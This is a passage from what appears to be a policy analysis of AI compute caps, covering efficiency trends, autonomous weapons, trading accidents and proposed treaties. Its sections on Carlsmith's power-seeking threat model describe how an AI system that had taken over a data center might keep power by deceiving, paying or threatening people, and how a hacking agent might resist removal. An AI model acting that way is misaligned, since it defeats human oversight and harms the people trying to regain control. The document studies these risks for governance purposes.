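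Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their main method then treats a model's capability, C, as:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by g a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(g/k) each year. This factor is very sensitive to k, which had to be estimated from only 12 of Meta's Llama models. With g unchanged, halving k would turn a 6-fold yearly reduction into a 36-fold one.

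The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. It tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on the index. The median reduction was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Reductions for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. The researcher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

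A comparison of two Qwen models makes a high rate of improvement in training efficiency more believable. The newer model came out seven and a half months later and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year. But it also writes much longer answers, so part of the reduction in training compute is offset by extra compute at run time.

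### Why the estimates disagree

The studies measure different things. MIT CSAIL, where some of the 2024 study's researchers worked, quotes them as saying that their method leaves out progress on tasks that developers can tune a model to perform, such as coding and mathematics. MIRI's index includes these tasks, so its estimate also reflects reinforcement learning, reasoning at run time and perhaps some training aimed at the benchmarks.

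MIRI also measures how quickly developers reproduce an ability that some model already has. This is easier than being first, partly because developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, a practice called distillation. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large one.

Measured progress can come from scale as well as from new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers tested the main innovations in small models, these accounted for less than a factor of ten. Their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as training runs get larger.

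*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has some advantage over older networks in small training runs and ten times that advantage in large ones. As developers scale up, some methods of measuring progress would show another tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had changed the algorithm since the switch to transformers.

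He also looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. His rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5, and better data 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for training, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 per year.

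### How long a capability stays above a cap

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, as much as Grok 4, and the law sets a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute requirement has to fall 50-fold before a developer can legally train a model with that capability. If it falls by a factor of r each year, this takes:

t = ln(50) / ln(r) years

| Reduction per year (r) | Time until the capability fits under the cap |
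|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 7.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 11 months |

These times assume that progress continues at the same rate under the cap, but a cap could slow it. Improvements that help most in large runs would be worth less to developers who couldn't do large runs. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about a tenth as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1's, but the most effective of DeepSeek's innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* A cap that stopped everyone from training larger models would also end the supply of new, stronger models to distill, although developers could still distill existing ones. So the rates of 16 and 60 are probably too high if everyone obeys the cap.

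Progress could also speed up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that AI may take over research on training algorithms relatively early. It concludes that, because training to a given level of capability takes less and less compute, inspectors who want to detect such training must monitor a growing share of the world's compute or start by monitoring a large share.

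### Why breadth may stay expensive

None of these trends shows that the compute needed for broad competence will keep falling until it is small. No known method has yet produced broad competence from scratch with little compute. TRM and the XLand agents took far less compute than a frontier model, but none of them is broadly competent. Small language models are broader, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and the better ones often learn from larger models too.

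A person doesn't start from scratch either, since evolution produced the newborn's brain, and the lifetime figure leaves that out. Byrnes can reply that what evolution produced fits in a small genome, but a small genome can still be hard to find.

People also learn from their culture. Byrnes points out that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language without having one to copy, which suggests that human learning can produce a good deal by itself. But no child has reinvented calculus or modern medicine alone. A machine can read what people have already written, so this reliance on culture is less of a problem for AI trained with little compute. Still, the lifetime figure applies only to a learner with teachers and books.

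The comparison with Grok 4 also overstates how efficiently humans learn, because one person has much narrower knowledge than a frontier language model. Few people are experts in both contract law and organic chemistry. Training 1,000 human experts in different fields from birth would take 1,000 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁷ FLOP at the central estimate, twice as much as Grok 4's training. Machines could share a general education and specialize afterwards, which would reduce the total. But the human figure is still a better guide to how much compute it takes to develop the ability to learn almost anything than to acquire broad expertise.

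A model also needs storage capacity to know a great deal, and Li's results suggest that models of a given size retain hardly any more obscure facts than they did in 2023. The compute needed to store facts may therefore not be falling as rapidly as the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. If so, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would limit knowledge beyond the textbooks more effectively, but it still wouldn't limit textbook knowledge, which probably fits under the cap already.

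## Whether narrow agents can cause a catastrophe

Even if broad competence continues to require a lot of training compute, a cap on that compute leaves narrow agents legal. Aguirre accepts this because he thinks governments can manage the risks of narrow tools, as they do with other powerful technologies. Whether he is right depends on the kind of catastrophe. People could use narrow agents to kill on a large scale. Narrow agents could also interact in unplanned ways and do great damage before anyone stops them. A third possibility is that an AI system escapes human control and holds on to power despite people's attempts to take it back.

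Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts losing control of an AI system with disasters such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. An AI system that doesn't seek power could also do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people move to stop it. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how such a system could cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An attack or accident that killed a million people wouldn't meet that definition.

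### Autonomous weapons in use by 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Most of the drones in the news are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot chooses the target by remote control. Software that only recommends targets isn't an autonomous weapon either. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) gives the example of Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has used to help identify targets in Gaza.

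There is little public evidence that autonomous weapons have been used. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts, but not on a wide scale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) mentions growing concern about such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Outsiders can't easily check these reports, because a drone's wreckage may look the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

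In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had pursued retreating fighters with drones, including the Kargu-2, which can attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone.

### What limits a drone attack

A small attack drone can usually strike only once, so the number of people an attacker can kill depends on how many drones the attacker has. Software is free to copy, but someone has to build, arm, transport and launch each drone. For a country at war, manufacturing is no longer much of an obstacle. Ukraine's defense ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones that year, at roughly $600 each.

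Pilots are a tighter limit, since each usually flies one drone at a time over a radio link that the enemy can jam. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that autonomy removes this limit, so that a few people could launch as many weapons as they could afford. Flight control needs negligible training compute. A racing controller can't find a person in a street, so a weapon also needs software that recognizes targets, but this doesn't require a general system.

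A lawful attack demands much more, because the laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. That takes some of the broad knowledge of people and situations that driving requires. An attacker who doesn't care who dies doesn't need this knowledge, so indiscriminate attacks, the most criminal use of these weapons, are technically the easiest.

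A criminal group would still have to obtain explosives, store thousands of drones and get them within range of the target, which would give the police several chances to notice. The UN human rights office has warned that unless countries prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, such groups could get them increasingly easily. An army would face fewer obstacles, but it can already kill on a huge scale with artillery and bombs. Autonomous drones would let it do so with fewer soldiers. An attack that killed thousands seems possible with narrow agents alone, but killing millions would take an industrial supply of drones and a defender who couldn't respond.

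### The state of international talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. At a conference in Geneva that November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom.

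All 128 parties to the treaty must agree to any decision, so they settled on two more years of work. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

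Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate outside the treaty, where no single country has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Countries banned landmines this way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that agreement.

The campaigners' proposals define a weapon by what it does, so they would apply no matter how little compute its training took. Max Tegmark, a founder of Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, criticized the Geneva outcome, saying the weapons "enable atrocities" while states keep talking. Someone can evidently support limits on compute without relying on them to control these weapons.

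### Skilled tools with little agency

Biological design models are a serious concern, even though they have almost no agency, because pathogens copy themselves. A biological attack could therefore do far more harm than its initial size suggests, whereas a drone attack is limited by the supply of drones.

These models propose new proteins or genetic sequences with properties the user requests. As with AlphaFold, the user supplies the goal, judges whether the output makes sense, and has to make and test the result in a laboratory. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute.

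Carlsmith includes designing a new virus among the dangers of specialized systems, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. In 2023 the researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models may help more people do what experts can already do, while biological design tools may let experts cause more harm than they could before. If he is right, a design tool by itself is most dangerous when experts use it. Someone with less knowledge might combine it with a general model that explains how to use it, although a model's explanations can't fully replace laboratory experience.

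Deliberate harm does not require an AI system to be agentic or general. One dangerous skill may be enough if a person supplies the agency and the other skills.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Accidents among narrow agents have already happened in financial markets, where programs trade with one another faster than people can follow. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Share prices were already falling because of bad economic news from Europe, and there were fewer and fewer buyers. The crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

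| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Selling by the fund, high-speed trading firms and others pushes the price down about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed firms trade over 27,000 contracts but keep only about 200 of them |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |

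The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, according to the official report, which *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes. It took no account of the price. When the program sold a contract, high-speed firms bought it and quickly resold it to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. A simplified model shows when this gets out of hand:

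V_next = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × V

V is the trading volume in one minute and V_next the volume in the next. B is trading unrelated to the program, and m is the number of further trades that each sale by the program sets off. If m is below about 10, the volume settles. If m is higher, the volume grows every minute and the program sells ever faster. The figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* imply that in the 14 seconds before the pause, high-speed firms traded about 135 contracts for each one they kept.

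The main share indexes, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Chilton, one of the regulators, concludes in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. US authorities later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

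Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had a simpler accident on August 1, 2012. It installed new code incorrectly in the program that sent its orders to the market. This activated an old, defective function that didn't detect when an order had been filled, so the program kept sending more. According to the SEC (2013), the American securities regulator, the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. Investors rescued it, and it later merged with a competitor.

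The fund's program and Knight's both followed simple rules, and Knight's was barely pursuing a goal. They could cause this damage without being intelligent because people had connected them to billions of dollars and let them act faster than anyone could check.

### The safeguards that followed

In June 2010 the SEC approved trial rules that paused trading in a single stock after a large, sudden price move. In May 2012 it approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades at prices too far from the stock's recent price. It also revised the rules for halting the whole market, which include a 15-minute pause to give people time to assess a fall in prices.

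These measures address feedback between programs, but Knight's failure came from inside one firm. A 2010 rule already required brokers to have controls on their access to the market, and Knight broke it. The firm had no check that compared the orders leaving its program with the orders coming in. Before the market opened, its computers also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

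Automatic limits were tested again on August 24, 2015, when a pause gave traders time to think but didn't prevent a turbulent morning. The E-Mini fell to its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and trading in it paused for five minutes. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reports that a large fund tracking the same index still opened 5.2% below its previous close.

### Scharre's "flash war"

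Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, argues in his book *Army of None* (2018) that something like the flash crash could happen between armed forces. Suppose two countries let autonomous ships or aircraft respond to threats without waiting for orders, because the slower side would lose. One machine mistakenly classifies a maneuver as an attack and fires. The other side's machines fire back, and the fighting spreads before commanders know how it began.

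Scharre thinks war lacks the features that kept the flash crash short. War has no equivalent of an exchange that can pause both sides. Each side keeps its software secret, so neither can test how the two will interact. Missile strikes also can't be undone, whereas exchanges canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices after the flash crash.

Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British aircraft and an American one as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Those accidents didn't set off a chain reaction, and there is no public evidence that a flash war has happened.

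The harm from an accidental attack by automated weapons would depend on which weapons people let the machines control. Patrol boats would run out of ammunition, and any further escalation would then depend on human commanders. They might recognize the mistake, but they would have to decide quickly, perhaps with their own people dead and no way to verify that the attack was an accident. The worst case would be an automatic system with authority to launch nuclear weapons, which could kill millions by following a fixed rule, with no broad knowledge or desire for power. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That restriction addresses the danger directly, whereas a limit on training compute would do almost nothing to reduce it.

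### What keeping power requires

An accident ends when the weapons run out or someone cuts the connection. A system that wants to keep power has to prevent that. Carlsmith focuses on AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems:

- Advanced capability: the system does better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
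- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world.

A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans ahead, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too.

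Suppose a system has taken over a data center and the owners want it back. They can cut off the electricity, block its network connections, or pretend to give in while they prepare something else. To predict what they will do, the system needs to model people, including what they know and whom they trust. It also needs money, computers, electricity, and people or robots to repair the equipment. It may get people's help by paying, deceiving or threatening them. When the owners try something it hasn't seen before, it has to find a new response.

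Carlsmith lists such needs partly to show that a system could seek power and fail to get it. A system that outperforms every individual human could still lose to a large organization with good technology, including other AI systems. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He describes these figures as subjective and unstable.

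### Whether a narrow agent could manage without it

The drone controller Swift can't defend itself against someone removing its battery, because it has no representation of people or batteries, and flying better wouldn't change that. An agent trained to resist one way of being turned off would be harder to stop that way, but its opponents could use another.

The Go experiments are the closest evidence of what happens when people keep looking for weaknesses in a narrow agent. Attackers kept finding ways to beat KataGo, which couldn't repair itself, so its developers had to retrain it. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models also suggests that a narrow agent would struggle against persistent opponents. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to an agent with the single goal of staying in power, but resourceful opponents would keep setting that agent new problems, and it would need a good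 model of its surroundings to solve them.

Computer worms, programs that spread by copying themselves, can reach many computers without understanding anything about people, but WannaCry and Conficker did not adapt to defenses on their own. In May 2017 WannaCry infected about 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. A security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that appeared in its code. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was harder to stop, largely because the people behind it released new versions as defenders blocked the old ones.

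Pathogens are a better counterexample, because they adapt through mutation and natural selection. Some have survived centuries of human efforts to eliminate them. So something without a model of the world can persist against resistance and kill millions. But a virus doesn't have the kind of control that matters here, such as the ability to redirect an economy or stop people from developing a vaccine. A self-copying program that changed at random would also have a harder time than a virus, because most random changes would break it.

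Carlsmith warns that a system very skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, even if it were bad at everything else. VibeThinker-3B, the small reasoning model, is some evidence that strong programming doesn't require a frontier-sized training run. A hacking agent of this kind would be much harder to remove than WannaCry because it might find new weaknesses as defenders fixed old ones, which neither worm could do.

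Whether a narrow agent could keep power would depend on how much it could do through computers alone. Today people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines, and they could disconnect important networks, though this would be very disruptive. The agent would have to persuade or coerce some of these people, which takes a good understanding of people. In a more automated economy, it could control more of what it needs by hacking. An agent might therefore need less breadth to keep power as automation spreads.

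A specialized APS system may have only one advanced skill, but it isn't a narrow agent in this report's sense, because it needs a broad enough model of the world to understand what power would do for it. Nobody knows how much training compute that understanding takes. It could be much less than a frontier model requires, since a system can understand off switches and bank accounts without knowing organic chemistry. The evidence from games and worms supports only the weaker claim that a system without this understanding is very unlikely to hold power against people trying to remove it.

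### Narrow agents directed by a general system

A general system could make up for what narrow agents lack. A language model might choose targets, read reports about the defenders and change the plan, while small controllers flew the drones. Carlsmith points out that a well-coordinated set of specialized systems can act like a general agent. Such a set could have strategic awareness even if most of the systems in it had none.

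We can judge how much of the danger comes from each part by asking what would happen if it were replaced. The attack would continue, perhaps less efficiently, with different flight software or human pilots. If a fixed script replaced the language model, the drones would still fly, but they would stop adapting and their opponents could learn to predict them. Most of the danger of losing control therefore comes from the general system that plans, but most of the danger in a single attack comes from the weapons, because the planner can't bomb anyone without them.

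The planning may be spread across several models. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how general ability could come from many AI services that each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. Drexler doesn't think such a collection has to behave like one agent, but he acknowledges that it could help bad actors and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behavior. If agent-like behavior came from the way the services were connected, inspecting them one at a time could miss it. Aguirre also expects people to combine narrow tools into sophisticated systems, and he relies on human oversight to keep those systems safe.

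But a small group of people might use narrow agents to keep power that it would otherwise lose, without any AI system escaping human control. A dictator already understands people, money and threats, and can change plans when opponents resist, but needs others to obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Autonomous weapons would carry out such an order, although technicians would still have to maintain and supply them.

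## What a compute cap would and would not stop

Laws and proposals have used training compute as a proxy for several properties, but not for agency. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order set compute thresholds above which developers have extra duties. Aguirre and the non-profit MIRI want caps, which would make training runs above a set size illegal.

### What existing rules use compute to detect

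The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Nobody can list all those tasks, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

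The guidelines describe 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, such a model would train on about 17 trillion tokens. Training the Commission's eight reference models took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups.

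Under the guidelines, a model's breadth can matter more than its training compute in deciding whether it is general-purpose. The guidelines give several examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that aren't general-purpose. Models that only play chess or video games, or only predict the weather, don't meet the criterion because they don't generate language or images. Models that only transcribe speech, read text aloud, compose music or repair damaged images meet it, but the Commission excludes them because they are narrow. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

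The AI Act uses its second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, as a sign of capability. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it is at least as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than presumed, but can't avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

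The US order, since rescinded, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*. The lower figure makes sense if a single skill can make a narrow model dangerous. The protein model ESM3, trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, was above the biological threshold but far below the main one.

### Two proposed caps

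Aguirre would set a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation used to produce any AI output, including the model's training. He chose a figure higher than any training run had used up to March 2025, and expects governments may have to lower it as methods improve.

He would also cap a system's computing speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips. At that speed, a system could perform the 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP that o3 probably used on each ARC-AGI puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds. The cap wouldn't affect a racing drone, which needs far less computation per second.

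MIRI's limits are much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to stop countries from building AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would sign first. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. People could keep using existing models of any size and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same figures.

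| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What compute is a sign of | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³, with language, image or video output | Generality | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Capability equal to the most advanced models | Risk assessment, incident reports, security |
| US order (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | Capability | Reporting |
| US order, biological models | 10²³ | A dangerous specialist skill | Reporting |
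| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Capability, and through it risk | Ban |
| MIRI | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Progress toward superintelligence | Monitoring and ban |

### Which systems fall below each cap

The next table applies three possible caps to systems from earlier in this report. The middle cap, 10²⁵ FLOP, is a threshold the EU uses, though the EU doesn't ban models above it. The table counts only the compute for each system's own training run, including its base model.

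| System | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Races a drone | up to 5 × 10¹⁶ | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| AdA | Adapts to new tasks in one simulator | under 10²³ | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| AlphaGo Zero | Plays Go | 3 × 10²³ | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| VibeThinker-3B | Solves mathematics and programming problems | about 4 × 10²³ | Legal | Legal | Legal |
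| ESM3 | Designs proteins | about 10²⁴ | Borderline | Legal | Legal |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model trained to reason | about 4 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Legal | Legal |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | Language model trained as an agent | about 8 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Borderline | Legal |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | Language model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Banned | Legal |
| Grok 4 | Language model | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | Banned | Legal |

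A system's place in the table has little to do with agency. Swift and AlphaGo Zero pursue their goals at least as consistently as any of the language models, and all three caps would allow both. The lowest cap clearly bans only broad language models. A cap therefore does restrict breadth, as Aguirre hopes, but only breadth that comes from a large training run.

The middle cap would still allow models with a good deal of general ability. DeepSeek-R1 falls below it. The training compute estimate for MiMo-V2.6 Pro, a capable agent from 2026, is close to the cap but leaves out some stages of training.

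Aguirre's cap wouldn't ban anything in the table. Grok 4 used half the compute it allows, and if the largest training runs had kept growing at their recent rate of fivefold a year, they would have reached the cap about five months later. The cap would prevent further growth in training compute but not remove the general systems that existed when he wrote.

Any cap would give developers a reason to get more from each operation. Aguirre expects them to spend perhaps half the allowed compute on general training and half on a narrower range of skills, producing systems that are superhuman in those skills and have nearly human general intelligence. He presents this as a benefit, but such a system might also have one dangerous skill and enough understanding of people to use it strategically. Carlsmith worries about this kind of specialized system.

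### What the count includes

Whether a system is legal can depend on how its training compute is counted. Under Aguirre's rules, developers would count every computation that could have changed an output. AlphaGo Zero's practice games would count because they produced its training data. The total for a small model trained on a larger model's answers would also include the larger model's training compute. VibeThinker-3B first learned from stronger models' solutions, so its total would be much higher than the one in the table.

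The tracing would stop wherever a person had significantly changed an input. If people edit and publish text written by a language model, the compute behind that text may not count toward the total for a model later trained on it. Aguirre would also leave out experimental models that people tried and discarded, so the cap would limit the compute that goes into a finished system but not the compute a company uses for research.

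Later training raises a more serious problem, because making an existing language model more agentic usually takes little compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's later training for R1 took about 5% as much GPU time as training its base model, so a company could turn someone else's language model into an agent and stay well below the threshold.

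MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on later training is stricter but leaves a similar gap. The reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6 Pro might fall within the limit and so be legal with approval. Training the small travel-planning agent wouldn't need monitoring, because it took less than a hundredth of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring starts. MIRI accepts the continued use of existing models because it thought the frontier models of the time weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. But the treaty would also exempt any more capable models that companies trained before it took effect.

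### The case for using compute anyway

The best argument for a compute limit is that regulators can apply it before a dangerous system exists. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP in advance, but can't know exactly what the model will be able to do until training is under way. By then, MIRI argues, it might be too late to contain the model. MIRI also argues that compute roughly tracks capability and cost, and that outsiders can verify compute use by monitoring chips. It adapts these reasons from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

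Chips are also easier to control than software. MIRI would require owners to move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't find every cluster that small. Aguirre would build some of the enforcement into the chips, which could prove their location, block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission.

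Critics mostly object to how much governments infer from a model's training compute. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds, as governments were then using them, would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The same year, the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but thought regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

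The EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold works roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend, as a filter that a model's actual breadth can override. A cap is harder to defend on these grounds because compute alone determines what is banned. Its supporters can reply that some mistaken bans are acceptable if the cap prevents a catastrophe. That reply is weaker if the cap mistakenly permits a dangerous system, and MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require. It calls its own figure a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't be enough with the methods available when the treaty took effect.

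Better methods would undermine a compute cap, so MIRI also wants to restrict research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose systems. The cap therefore depends on controlling ideas as well as chips, which is much more intrusive and harder to verify than controlling chips alone. MIRI's proposed treaty would still permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

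Thresholds that only trigger duties have a different problem, because they cover more models as AI companies grow. The first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP came out in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator would have to examine all of them or keep raising the threshold.

### Rules for what a cap misses

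For narrow agents, the simplest remedy is to regulate what people do with them, as the proposed weapons ban and the safeguards on automated trading do. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* also proposes laws against AI systems impersonating people and strict limits on releasing powerful models to the public, since users can remove the models' safeguards. Rules on use work best where someone controls the setting, as a stock exchange does, and do much less to stop a criminal who already has the software and drones.

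Aguirre's liability scheme is based on the properties of the system itself. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would be liable for harm even if they weren't careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability, which generally requires fault, would apply if a developer could show that its system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. Aguirre defines a passive system as one that can do very little without direct human control, even after modest modification. The condition about modification could keep many language models from counting as passive.

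The scheme also has a compute-based exemption for systems trained and run at no more than a tenth of the caps. If regulators chose the highest figure this allows, 10²⁶ FLOP for training, DeepSeek-R1, MiMo-V2.6 Pro and Llama 3.1 could all meet the training condition, however autonomous someone made them. A lower figure would reduce the risk of exempting highly autonomous systems.

Aguirre's safety tiers would rank some systems very differently from a compute cap. A system that is strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence belongs in a low tier, while one that is strong in two must be registered before training. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so it wouldn't need registration. Swift, a drone controller, would need it if his definitions are read literally, because it acts by itself (autonomy) and matches expert pilots (intelligence). He recognizes that the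 tiers can also underrate a system, and suggests that an expert virology model should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

A direct limit on autonomy would require evidence about what the system can't do. Aguirre wants developers to state the probability of a failure and justify it, as engineers do for aircraft. A mathematical proof could guarantee, for example, that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can do this for the behavior of a large neural network.

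Tests could also measure generality directly. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research service, first exclude models that can't take instructions for varied tasks, which would rule out Swift and the Go programs immediately. The remaining models answer questions in four areas:

- attention and search
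- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

A model's score in each area is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers want to calibrate the scale so that each level is ten times harder for people than the one before, with about one person in 1,000 able to answer a question at level 3. Calibrating the highest levels would be expensive, because confirming level 5 directly would mean testing around 100,000 people.

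On the existing scale, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 4.13, while the largest Llama 3.1 model averaged 3.73. If the Qwen model's base was trained on 18 trillion tokens, it took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/25 of Llama's compute. Burden and colleagues tried pass marks between 3 and 4. With a pass mark of 4, of these two models, only the Qwen one would count as general-purpose.

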